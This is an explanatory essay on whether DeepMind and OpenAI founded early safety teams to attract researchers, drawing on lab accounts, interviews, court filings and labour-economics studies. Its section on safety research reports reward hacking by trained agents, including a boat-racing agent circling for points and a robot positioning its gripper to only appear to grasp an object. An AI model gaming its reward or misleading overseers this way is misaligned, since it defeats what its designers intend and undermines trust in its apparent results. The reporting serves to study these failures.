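# Did early AI labs build safety teams to recruit researchers? DeepMind and OpenAI, 2015–2018

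## DeepMind, OpenAI and their first safety teams

DeepMind and OpenAI are artificial intelligence laboratories in London and San Francisco, respectively. Between 2015 and 2018, both were trying to build machines with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability, and both paid small groups of researchers to work out how such machines might do harm. Their reasons for doing so are not obvious, since neither lab yet had a product that clearly needed this work.

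Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in September 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for £400 million, when it had around 75 employees, according to Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind*, a wiki chronology. Hassabis once described DeepMind's plan as "solving intelligence, and then using that to solve everything else." Most people first heard of the lab in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.

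OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit research company on 11 December 2015. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever was research director and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. Donors had committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. By the summer of 2017 about 55 people worked there.

### What the labs sold

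All of DeepMind's £40.2 million in revenue in 2016 came from work for other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to the UK accounts cited in Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. Staff and related costs that year were £104.7 million, more than double the 2015 figure. By 2018 DeepMind's staff costs had reached £398 million, BNN Bloomberg reported, and its loss had grown faster than its revenue.

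OpenAI sold nothing, and in its 2016 application for tax-exempt status it told the US tax authority that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to the Associated Press story *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, published by ABC News. The annual filings on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page show that donations made up at least 99.8% of income in each of the three years. The largest other item in 2016 was $22,393 in rent.

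| Year | DeepMind revenue | DeepMind loss | OpenAI donations | OpenAI income from services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40.2m | £123.5m | $13.8m | $0 |
| 2017 | £54.4m | £302.2m | $33.2m | $0 |
| 2018 | £102.8m | £470.2m | $49.9m | $0 |

What OpenAI (2020) called "our first commercial product" arrived in 2020: an interface through which customers could send text to its language models.

DeepMind did have some products, though, and its machine learning reached users mostly through its owner, Google. Its software cut the energy bill of Google's data centres, and Suleyman said in 2015 that Google was already running DeepMind's deep learning tools in many of its production systems. DeepMind's engineers also built an app with the UK's National Health Service for hospital staff monitoring kidney patients.

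### What a safety team does

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Nobody had built AGI by 2015, and OpenAI's founders wrote that it was hard to predict when anyone would. Both labs worked mostly on capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more. DeepMind's AlphaGo is an example. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers intend. A safety team is a named group inside a lab that researches how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it.

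Alignment is harder than it sounds. Both labs relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a programmer writes the rule that determines the reward. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI, described an agent that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there, scoring well without ever finishing the race, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

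Before joining OpenAI, Amodei had drawn up a list of such failures with colleagues at Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. The paper, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is about accidents, by which they mean unintended and harmful behavior. Reward hacking is one of its five problems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a blog post published with the paper, explained all five with homely cases:

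- A robot that earns reward for seeing few dirty surfaces may stop looking for dirt (reward hacking).
- A robot told to move an object may knock over whatever stands in the way, unless someone has thought to penalize each possible breakage (negative side effects).
- A cleaning robot's owner can't judge every action, so the robot has to learn from rare feedback and rough stand-ins such as visible dirt (scalable oversight).
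- An agent that learns by trial and error has to learn about ledges without falling off one (safe exploration).
- An image classifier may be confidently wrong about pictures unlike the ones it trained on (distributional shift).

The team's daily work looks much like other machine learning research. They train an agent, watch it misbehave, change the method and publish. The best-known early project was a collaboration between the two labs, and *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes it from DeepMind's side. The project aimed to train agents without a hand-written reward rule. The agent starts by acting at random. Every so often, a person watches two clips of its behavior, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices what the person seems to want, and the agent trains on the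 predictor's scores. As the agent improves, the person judges new pairs of clips and the process repeats.

About 900 such judgments, which took a person less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a clumsier flip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). But a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. When the human feedback stopped too early in the table-tennis game Pong, the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to win the point. The method didn't work at all in a couple of other games.

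It's hard to say whether this was safety research or capabilities research. The technique let the labs train agents on tasks for which nobody knew how to write a reward, which is a gain in capability, and Amodei told Wiblin that some colleagues saw the paper as ordinary machine learning with no visible link to AGI. That didn't bother him, because he wanted safety work to be useful as machine learning, which gave it a feedback loop. Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, went further. 80,000 Hours summarizes his view as that work on robust and reliable AI is no more a side-project than keeping a bridge standing is a side-project in bridge design. If Kohli is right, asking why a lab would pay for safety is a bit like asking why an engineering firm would pay for load calculations, although the firm, unlike the labs, has people waiting to use what it builds.

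### When the teams became visible

Neither team has a clean founding date. What exists is a trail of papers, job announcements and interviews:

- June 2016: Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute presented a method for interrupting a learning agent without teaching it to dodge interruptions. Orseau called the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research", in the account by Pickles, in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*. That is safety research at DeepMind, but not yet a visible team.
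- July 2016: Amodei joined OpenAI from Google Brain, a month after *Concrete Problems* appeared. The staff update in which OpenAI introduced him that August mentioned the paper and no safety team.
- Late 2016: DeepMind hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into what Krakovna called its "AI safety group". Business Insider reported the hires but could not establish when the group had formed, and DeepMind did not immediately answer its questions.
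- 12 and 13 June 2017: announcing the human-feedback project, Leike and colleagues wrote that DeepMind had "a team dedicated to technical AI Safety". A day later OpenAI credited its own half of the work to "OpenAI's safety team" and, in the same sentence, invited readers to apply to join.
- July 2017: Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's safety team was "so far, myself and Paul Christiano", with a third person due in a few weeks.
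- November 2017: TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) gave Amodei's title as Team Lead for Safety Research.

DeepMind's safety group was hiring by late 2016 and may be a good deal older. OpenAI's formed sometime between Amodei's arrival and the following June. It had two people out of a staff of 55, or under 4%, and Amodei put the number who did at least some technical safety work at three or four. One persuasive hire and a sympathetic boss could account for a team that small.

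### Why the order of events is a puzzle

OpenAI had a safety team by June 2017 but no product until 2020. That order is a problem for the common product-demand explanation of alignment research, which holds that companies fund it because their products need it to work or sell. For example, a company selling a chatbot would fund research to stop it from insulting customers or ignoring instructions. DeepMind's case is less clear because it did work for Google throughout this period. But the safety research it published in 2016 and 2017 concerned Atari games, simulated robots and the interruption of learning agents, none of which a hospital or data centre needed at the time.

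In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk (2017) asked Amodei why anyone should need to do safety work for altruistic reasons, since industry also wants learning systems to do what people want. Amodei answered that safety and transparency research has short-term benefits but larger long-term ones, so companies will tend to underinvest in it. He added that the field had more promising directions than researchers, so what got explored depended heavily on researchers' interests. If so, those interests may explain the origin of these teams at least as much as customer demand does.

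Product demand could still explain the investment, since a lab may invest before it has anything to sell. Leike and colleagues wrote that telling a system what people want becomes more important as machine learning moves into the real world, which could be read as a commercial reason to prepare early. But the more distant the product, the harder it is to distinguish a commercial motive from a simple belief that powerful AI will need to be safe.

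The recruiting explanation is also commercial. Both labs were competing for a small pool of machine learning researchers, some of whom worried about where the technology was going. The strong version of the explanation is that the labs created safety teams to attract and keep researchers. The weak version is that they created the teams for other reasons, but made them larger or kept them longer because they helped with hiring.

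The recruiting explanation has two rivals. The conviction explanation is that the labs created safety teams because their founders believed AGI could be dangerous. The researcher-and-donor explanation is that researchers and funders who already cared about safety brought the work into the labs. The weak form of the recruiting explanation is compatible with either rival. The strong form is a claim about what the people in charge were trying to do, so supporting it requires evidence of their intentions.

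### Five things that are easy to confuse

Much of the evidence on these questions concerns a lab's mission, openness, nonprofit structure or stated commitment to safety rather than its safety team, meaning the people it employs to work on safety. A mission is the lab's stated purpose, openness is its practice of publishing papers and code, and nonprofit structure is a legal form that governs who may profit. A lab can promise to work on safety, or declare its concern about it, without employing anyone to work on the problem.

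OpenAI's launch announcement combined a recruiting pitch, a call for openness and at least the beginning of a safety commitment, but it promised no safety team. The founders explicitly pitched the mission and nonprofit structure to researchers, writing that they believed "the goal and the structure are right" and hoped this was "what matters most to the best in the field." The announcement also encouraged researchers to publish and warned of the damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly." The copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on launch day, said AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's site today omits "safely".

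A lab can also have some of the five without the others, and some can conflict. DeepMind had a safety group while belonging to one of the largest companies in the world, so a lab doesn't have to be a nonprofit to have one. Openness and safety were in some tension from the start. Open Philanthropy (2017), a funder that recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, wrote that it had disagreed with the lab's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, since some breakthroughs might need to stay secure. By about the same time, OpenAI said on its mission page that it expected, in the long term, to keep some technologies private when there were safety concerns. International Business Times reported that DeepMind set up a unit called Ethics & Society in October 2017 to study matters such as privacy and economic impact. That unit was separate from the technical safety team.

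The distinction between a lab's commitment to safety and its safety team is the easiest to miss. Amodei told Wiblin that most people at OpenAI thought the safety issues were worth thinking about, but many doubted that useful work on them was possible so soon. Someone could have joined OpenAI in 2016 because its founders took the dangers of AGI seriously, without caring whether it employed two safety researchers or none.

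## The view that safety was a way to recruit

The journalist Karen Hao has made the fullest case that OpenAI adopted its high-minded mission partly to recruit researchers. She spent three days at the company in 2019 and profiled it in 2020, after which OpenAI refused to talk to her for three years. For *Empire of AI* (2025), her critical history of the company, she interviewed more than 260 people who worked there or were close to it.

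### Hao's argument

In 2015, Google had more money than a new lab could hope to match, had started earlier and already employed many of the best researchers. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao says that Sam Altman, unable to compete on capital or on being first, "needed some other kind of ingredient there to really recruit talent." He found it in a nonprofit with "a really compelling mission." Hao says the mission was also meant to win public goodwill and make OpenAI's name.

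In an interview for RNZ's *Exposing the 'brute force' of AI* (2026), Hao described the pitch to candidates as a choice between working for "a faceless corporation" and "a mission-driven nonprofit." De Haro's *How AI Companies Became Empires*, an article based on a conversation with Hao, includes safety in the pitch. It describes the nonprofit's purpose as building safe AI for everyone's benefit, which signaled to idealistic researchers that they would be doing "something bigger than optimizing ad clicks."

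After hiring its researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI still lacked money for computers, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise billions from investors. Hao told Big Think it was "sort of logical" that the founders quickly dropped the nonprofit aspect once it got in the way of their original goal, which she takes to have been dominating AI in Google's place. The timing gives her argument some force, since people who value a structure for its own sake tend to keep it when it becomes expensive. But founders who sincerely wanted to build safe AGI could also have decided that they needed billions of dollars, so the 2019 change fits either motive.

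Hao also cites a 2013 blog post in which Altman quoted the line "The most successful people build religions" and added that the best way to build a religion seemed to be to build a company. So Altman was thinking about devotion as a business asset two years before he had OpenAI's mission to offer. But he was writing about startups in general, and I doubt many Silicon Valley founders would have disagreed.

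Hao doesn't think everyone at OpenAI was pretending. She told Big Think that she at first thought the talk of AI utopia and catastrophe was rhetoric, but changed her mind after meeting people whose "voices were trembling with anxiety" as they described AI killing their families. She thinks some of the people who made up the myths came to believe them.

A mission can help with hiring even if nobody adopted it for that purpose. A hospital known for its kindness will find it easier to hire nurses, but that doesn't mean it is kind in order to hire them. Hao mostly describes how the mission helped OpenAI. Her claim about why Altman chose it is narrower and harder to establish, and the strong form of the recruiting explanation depends on that claim.

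### What former employees told the court

Twelve former OpenAI employees made a similar charge in April 2025, when they asked to file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. An amicus brief lets people outside a case offer the judge information or arguments. Musk had sued the year before, accusing Altman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission. The twelve objected to OpenAI's plan to take control of its business away from the nonprofit, partly because, they said, the company had used that control to recruit people.

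Former OpenAI employees wrote in a brief siding with Elon Musk that the company often used its structure to recruit and regularly assured staff that the nonprofit's control was "critical" to the mission, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025). The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that, according to the brief, OpenAI made this pitch particularly to people concerned about AI safety. Some of them reportedly turned down offers from competitors such as Google and Anthropic because they trusted a nonprofit to keep development ethical.

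The declined offers are the best evidence in the brief, because people can misremember why they took a job, but they give something up when they turn down another. However, the Anthropic offers came after the years when OpenAI was setting up its first safety team, since Dario and Daniela Amodei only announced Anthropic in 2021. The Google offers could be older, but not by much, because all twelve worked at OpenAI at some point between 2018 and 2024.

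The brief also describes an all-staff meeting at OpenAI around the end of 2020, where Altman reportedly said that the nonprofit's oversight was "critical" to putting safety and broad benefit ahead of short-term financial gain. The audience already worked at OpenAI, so if the remark had anything to do with staffing, it was about keeping people.

One of the twelve, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov, went further in an attached three-page declaration about the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles the company published in 2018. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, quotes Markov as writing that OpenAI had used the charter as "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent" while it put no real check on the company's growth.

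Markov gave one of the bluntest versions of the recruiting explanation, based partly on how OpenAI treated departing employees. The company had required them to sign lifetime agreements not to criticize it if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Altman denied knowing about this, but documents with his signature later turned up. Markov concluded that Altman had lied to staff about the agreements and was therefore probably lying about other important things, including how sincerely OpenAI meant its charter. When the company announced its restructuring plan, Markov became more convinced that the charter and mission had been "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public" all along.

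Markov inferred the motive from how Altman behaved years later. He doesn't describe a meeting or a message in which anyone proposed the charter as a way to hire people. The inference may be right, but a leader who sincerely adopted a principle and abandoned it when it became inconvenient would look much the same from the outside. Markov also has competing interests. He now works for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

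OpenAI's public reply didn't address recruiting. *Ex-OpenAI staff oppose startup overhaul in Musk legal fight*, by Ghaffary and Nayak, quotes the company as saying, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same." The company added that it was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has a duty to the public as well as to shareholders, and that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work," had the same structure. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. That October, it carried out a version of the plan, with a nonprofit foundation overseeing the new corporation and holding about $130 billion of its equity.

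### Why the judge turned the brief away

In a footnote to her 1 May 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2025) refused permission to file the brief because it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her decide the legal issues.

When the judge refused the twelve former employees' filing, OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for Musk's claims to be thrown out. At that stage a judge generally asks whether the accusations would amount to a legal claim *if they were true*, as a commenter explains under *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the forum LessWrong. More facts from outsiders don't help answer that question, even if they are accurate. Another commenter there adds that Musk could have asked the former employees to give evidence directly. The refusal therefore doesn't count against what they said,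 but it also means that nobody cross-examined them about it in that filing.

The same order complicates Hao's account. Gonzalez Rogers quotes Musk's complaint, in which he alleges that in June 2015 he agreed to provide funding and help recruit top scientists on the condition that OpenAI would be a nonprofit. Musk had a motive to say this because he was trying to win a lawsuit. But if it's true, Altman had a reason to choose a nonprofit even if no researcher cared about it, because his most famous donor insisted.

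Gonzalez Rogers also noted that Musk had helped write OpenAI's public statements of December 2015. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told reporters that Altman had used the charitable mission as a "prop" to exploit Musk and "top AI talent," but if the launch announcement was meant to lure researchers, Musk had helped to prepare it.

### Who the twelve were

Most of the signatories had worked in AI safety, alignment or policy, according to Goldman, so they are good witnesses to how OpenAI talked to people who worried about AI, but less useful as a sample of its recruits. Someone who joined for the pay or the computers would have had little reason to sign a brief about a broken promise, and several of the twelve had already criticized OpenAI in public. The brief is decent evidence that the nonprofit structure mattered to some of the people OpenAI hired, but it doesn't show what share of the staff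 they were.

None of the twelve had joined OpenAI by June 2017, when it already had a safety team. They could have heard later from colleagues why the team existed, but the reported parts of the brief contain no such account. OpenAI published its charter the year after the team appeared, so the charter can't be why the team began, though it may have helped to keep the team going or to staff it.

### Safety work as the attraction

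Hao, Markov and Toberoff all describe a lab recruiting with a promise. A critic on an online forum for effective altruists made a different argument, about the safety work itself. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank rogue AI among the gravest dangers.) The critic had complained to the careers organization 80,000 Hours that its job board listed openings at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, including some for software engineers and IT support staff.

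The critic worried that a lab would publicize its alignment research to look careful, and so attract talented idealists who would spend their days making its systems more powerful. On this view, the safety researchers could do honest and even useful work and still add to the danger by drawing these people in. The critic also thought that labs might use safety work to fend off stricter regulation, a commercial motive unrelated to hiring.

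Others on the forum weren't persuaded. One asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Another argued that even a nearly ceremonial safety job is useful, since capabilities researchers will probably take the risks more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried. That argument is about whether people should take the jobs, though, and a lab could gain recruits from its safety team whether or not the team influenced its capabilities researchers.

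This version comes closest to the strong form of the recruiting explanation, but it has the least evidence. The critic raised it as a concern after ChatGPT came out, and named no engineer who had joined a lab because of its alignment research and no manager who had planned to use that research to recruit.

### From a promise to a team

If Hao and the former employees are right about everything, OpenAI used its mission and its nonprofit structure to hire people. That wouldn't show that it set up a safety team for the same reason, because announcing a mission costs almost nothing, while a team needs salaries and computers. The sources above mostly don't connect the use of the mission in hiring to the decision to set up a safety team.

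I think the most plausible link is credibility. Researchers who worried about AGI were also the most likely to ask what a lab was doing about it, and a lab that had not started would have had no good answer. Having a few people on the problem would have made a lab's promise to work on it believable. This would also explain why OpenAI's team was so small, since a lab that wants a team mainly to show good faith doesn't need a big one. But sincere founders who thought most of the useful work lay years ahead would probably also have started with a team of two, so its size is weak evidence either way.

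Labs may instead have offered safety work as a perk, to attract very good machine learning researchers who wanted to do it and whom the labs wanted for their general ability. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Hao writes that several of the things behind OpenAI's later commercial success began as safety projects, including scaling laws (rules for predicting how much a model improves as it grows) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. If Altman or Greg Brockman had guessed in 2016 that safety researchers would be this productive, that alone would have been a good reason to hire them. But Hao is describing how things turned out, and I wouldn't assume that anyone foresaw it.

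The same chapter also offers some support for a rival explanation, that researchers sought out OpenAI at least as much as it recruited them. Hao writes that many in OpenAI's safety group were early adherents of effective altruism, and that online forums encouraged believers to take jobs at labs that seemed to need watchdogs, naming OpenAI and DeepMind in particular. Hao is mainly describing the influx of 2021 and 2022, so we can't assume the same was true in 2016, but the account does show that OpenAI could recruit idealists who had themselves decided to go there.

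Hao's argument is harder to apply to DeepMind. She says Altman needed a mission because he couldn't match Google's money, but DeepMind already belonged to Google and was still hiring for a safety group by late 2016. So either DeepMind had some other reason for its group, or a safety team can help with hiring even when a lab can pay well. None of the people quoted above claims that OpenAI's launch in December 2015 forced DeepMind to offer its worried researchers something similar, though the dates would allow it.

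### What each form predicts

The strong form makes hiring the reason the teams existed, while the weak form makes it only a reason they grew or lasted. These are easy to blur together, so here is what one would expect to find if each were true:

| Evidence | If the strong form is true | If only the weak form is true |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' private messages from before the team existed | They discuss a safety team as a way to win or hold researchers | They give other reasons for a team, and hiring comes up later, when they decide how big it should be |
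| When the team appears | When a candidate the lab badly wants asks for one, or when staff threaten to leave | At any time, but it grows faster when hiring is hard |
| What recruiters tell candidates | They bring up the team early, including with people who would never work in it | They bring it up once it exists and they notice that candidates like it |
| What happens once researchers are easy to hire | The lab loses its reason to keep the team | The team shrinks or stops growing, but the original reason for it remains |

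The first row matters most because the other rows are only indirect evidence of the leaders' intentions. A founder's email proposing a safety team as a way to recruit a particular researcher would be powerful evidence, while an email about using the mission to recruit that researcher would be much weaker, for the reasons above. Finding no email about a safety team of this kind would count only modestly against the strong form, since people settle many hiring questions by talking.

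Both forms also require that safety mattered to someone the lab wanted to hire or keep. The clearest evidence would be capabilities researchers saying they joined or stayed partly because the lab had a safety team. The same statement from safety researchers is harder to interpret, because working on a safety team was their job. It supports the recruiting explanation only if the lab wanted them for something else as well, or if their arrival brought in other people.

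The weak form is very hard to refute, because almost any attractive feature of a workplace helps a little with hiring. It is worth asserting only if there is some sign that the team would have been smaller, or would have ended sooner, if it hadn't helped with hiring. It would be enough to find that the team's budget rose after a difficult hiring season, or that a manager kept the team because people threatened to quit.

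DeepMind and OpenAI said surprisingly little publicly about when their safety teams began. This is slight evidence against the strong form of the view, since a team can only attract researchers who know about it. When OpenAI did mention its team, it invited people to apply to that team, rather than using it to attract researchers to the rest of the lab. I put only a little weight on this, because the pool of top researchers was small enough that the labs could have made their pitch in private conversations.

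## How a cause can stand in for pay

A lab that wants to hire a researcher away from Google can offer more money or something that Google doesn't have. The recruiting explanation only makes sense if a safety team attracts at least some researchers more cheaply than a raise would. Economists have measured similar trade-offs between pay and other attractions of a job among data-entry workers, biologists and private-sector employees in Sweden. None of the studies below covered AI researchers, so it is unclear how much of their evidence applies here.

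### What workers give up for a better job

Employers usually have to pay extra to fill jobs that involve night shifts or danger, and can pay less for jobs with features workers value. Economists call this difference in pay a compensating wage differential. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* lists predictable schedules, safer conditions and greater autonomy as examples of valued features.

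If a lab pays all its researchers the same salary, the size of the discount depends on the least keen person it needs to hire. Suppose it needs 20 researchers. The keenest might give up $200,000 a year to work at a lab with a safety team, but if the twentieth would give up only $30,000, the lab can cut the salary by only $30,000 before it loses that person. A lab that negotiates with each recruit separately can save more, as long as it can tell who cares about having a safety team.

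A safety team is an unusual perk because its cost doesn't depend on how many employees value it. Free lunch for twice as many people costs about twice as much, but five safety researchers cost the same whether three or 30 of their colleagues are glad to have them.

### Matching workers to missions

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models employment when some workers care about their employer's purpose. An employer's project succeeds with probability equal to the worker's effort, e, which runs from 0 to 1. Effort places a burden of e²/2 on the worker, so each extra bit is harder than the last. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a small fixed wage, w, plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer. A worker who shares the mission also gets satisfaction worth θ from success, and therefore chooses e = b + θ.

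The satisfaction motivates the worker just as a bonus would, but the employer doesn't have to pay for it. If the worker has poor alternatives, the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ is larger than π. If π is 0.6, a worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time, while a worker with a θ of 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. The employer's expected profit, before subtracting the fixed wage, rises from 0.09 to 0.16.

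Top AI researchers had excellent alternatives, and an employer has to match strong outside offers. The bonus then becomes √(2(u − w)) − θ, where u is what the worker could get elsewhere. Everyone's pay goes up, but a worker who shares the mission still accepts a bonus smaller by θ than a colleague who cares only about money. The difference is only half of θ when workers have poor alternatives, so in this model a bidding war increases the discount an employer gets from its mission.

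However, the outside offer in the model comes from an employer with no mission. If a rival lab offers the same cause, a worried researcher can take the better-paid job without giving up the cause. DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety teams by June 2017, so neither could expect a researcher choosing between them to accept much less pay. The teams could still have helped the labs compete with employers that had none. Each lab would also have had a reason to keep its team as long as the other did, even if neither was saving money on salaries.

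Besley and Ghatak also show that workers end up with employers who share their mission. Any other arrangement is unstable, because a like-minded employer and worker could leave their current partners and both do better. In the basic model, employers don't choose their missions, so this sorting happens even when no employer has adopted a mission to attract workers. The movement of researchers worried about AI risk to labs that shared their concern is therefore poor evidence of a recruiting motive, since it would also fit labs that built safety teams out of conviction.

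The strong form of the claim requires an employer who changes the mission to please recruits. The paper also gives a simple example of this, in which a school decides how religious its curriculum should be. If the contract can fix the curriculum, the school does best by choosing the midpoint between its own ideal and the teacher's, which lets it pay a smaller bonus and still get more effort. Founders who wanted only capabilities research, but agreed to a safety team because the people they hoped to hire wanted one, would be making the same kind of compromise.

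### Scientists who pay to publish

The evidence closest to the case of an AI lab is about scientists who want to publish. Comparing the salaries of scientists who may publish with those who may not is misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. But postdoctoral biologists often hold several job offers at once, so an economist can compare offers to the same person. The offers with more freedom to do science paid less, even when university jobs were left out, though this result depended on comparing offers to the same person.

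*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) cites this research as evidence that employers can pay scientists less by catering to their preferences. It also cites a later finding that better-qualified scientists would give up more pay to publish than less qualified ones would. That lends some support to the recruiting explanation, since the labs were competing for the best researchers.

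Biologists with several job offers are a lot like the researchers whom DeepMind and OpenAI wanted. But publishing also builds a scientist's reputation, which can raise their next salary, so some of the pay they give up in order to publish is an investment. A capabilities researcher gets no such return from working at a lab that has a safety team. The biologists are therefore better evidence that OpenAI's openness helped it hire than that a safety team did.

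### Telling applicants about good works

In two experiments, Burbano changed what applicants knew about the employer's good works but kept the job the same. A capabilities researcher is in a similar position when a lab adds a safety team, since their own work doesn't change.

The first experiment used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Burbano asked 434 workers to name the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute job interpreting images. Those who had just read about the employer's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, 11% less than the 15.8 cents the rest asked for, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. Workers with perfect approval ratings reacted much more strongly. Without the message, they wanted about seven cents more than everyone else, and the message reduced that premium by about six cents.

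In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on the freelancing site Elance. Some applicants, chosen at random, read that the company wanted to have a "positive impact on the broader community and on the environment." Among the 79 people who bid for the work, those who saw the message asked for $73 on average, compared with $131 for those who didn't. Part of this gap came from a few very high bids, and it shrank to around $30 when Burbano dropped the extreme bids and adjusted for the bidders' experience and sex.

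Results from a 15-cent task may not apply to a research career, and the workers' reasons may not either. Burbano surveyed the Mechanical Turk workers who saw the message, and those who took it as a sign that the employer was trustworthy asked for about three cents less than those who didn't. They may have accepted less because they trusted the employer to pay them, rather than because they wanted to work for a good cause. OpenAI's recruits had little reason to worry about being paid, though they might well have preferred bosses who kept their promises.

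For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. They emailed details to 1,103 people who had shown interest, offering $11 or $15 an hour at random. About half the emails included four extra sentences explaining that some clients were charities, which the company served at cost. At $11 an hour, 30% of people applied after the plain email and 38% after the longer one. At $15, the figures were 41% and 49%. Overall, the four sentences raised applications by about 24%, three quarters of the effect of the extra $4 an hour.

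The cause also attracted better workers. The company hired 170 people to record details such as potholes from street photographs, and Hedblom and colleagues estimated that those who had applied after the longer email were naturally about 15% faster. This supports the recruiting explanation more strongly than the size of the applicant pool does, because a lab that wants a handful of exceptional researchers gains nothing from more ordinary applicants. Still, recording details quickly is not much like being good at machine learning.

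### Pay over whole careers

Some of the strongest evidence from ordinary careers comes from Sweden. *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026) uses pay records for the country's entire private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. The researchers had 300 people rate how environmentally sustainable 95 industries seemed, then compared the pay of similar workers in the same occupation and year. The main analysis covers men, because Sweden's military enlistment tests had measured their abilities.

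Men in the most sustainable fifth of industries earned about 8% less than similar men elsewhere. In occupations that exist in almost every industry, the gap was about 13%. It was about 5% for workers who moved between sustainable and other industries, and about 4% when Krueger and colleagues compared the firms with the best environmental ratings to others in the same industry. Neither shorter hours nor faster raises explained the gap. In a 2025 summary, Krueger and colleagues reported that the gap was especially large among white-collar workers and those with high cognitive skills, which makes it a bit more relevant to AI researchers.

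Nonprofits seem an obvious comparison for OpenAI, but researchers differ on how clear the evidence about their pay is. Barigozzi and Burani say it is well documented that workers earn less at nonprofits than at for-profit companies. Burbano calls the findings mixed and notes that less productive workers may choose nonprofits. If so, their lower pay doesn't show that they are giving up higher pay elsewhere.

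People also differ in which causes they like. In *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues ran an experiment with Brazilian job seekers on firms' environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. Opinions differed more about these practices than about any other nonwage feature of a job, and highly educated, white and politically liberal people liked them most. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* (2025) describes advertising such practices as a powerful but potentially divisive way to attract talent. A safety team could also be divisive, because a researcher who thinks talk of dangerous AGI is silly might prefer a lab that doesn't engage in it.

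### When a safety team pays for itself

A safety team can save a lab money on pay, and it can bring in people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. It covers its cost through hiring alone if

n·d + h·v > C

where n is the number of staff who accept lower pay because the team exists, d is how much each of them gives up per year, h is the number of extra people who join, v is how much each of those people is worth to the lab per year above their pay, and C is the yearly cost of the team. The extra hires don't count toward n, because any discount they accept is already part of v.

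Take an invented lab with five safety researchers who cost $400,000 each, or $2 million in total. If 20 of their colleagues each forgo $100,000, the lab saves $2 million and just breaks even without a single extra hire. Here is what happens when the numbers change:

| Invented case | n | d | h | v | Gain | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | $100,000 | 0 | – | $2.0m | $2.0m | Breaks even |
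| Half as many staff care | 10 | $100,000 | 0 | – | $1.0m | $2.0m | $1.0m short |
| Half as many care, but one star joins | 10 | $100,000 | 1 | $1.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m | Breaks even |
| Nobody takes less pay, but two stars join | 0 | – | 2 | $1.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m | Breaks even |
| Staff give up 5% of a $400,000 salary | 20 | $20,000 | 0 | – | $0.4m | $2.0m | $1.6m short |
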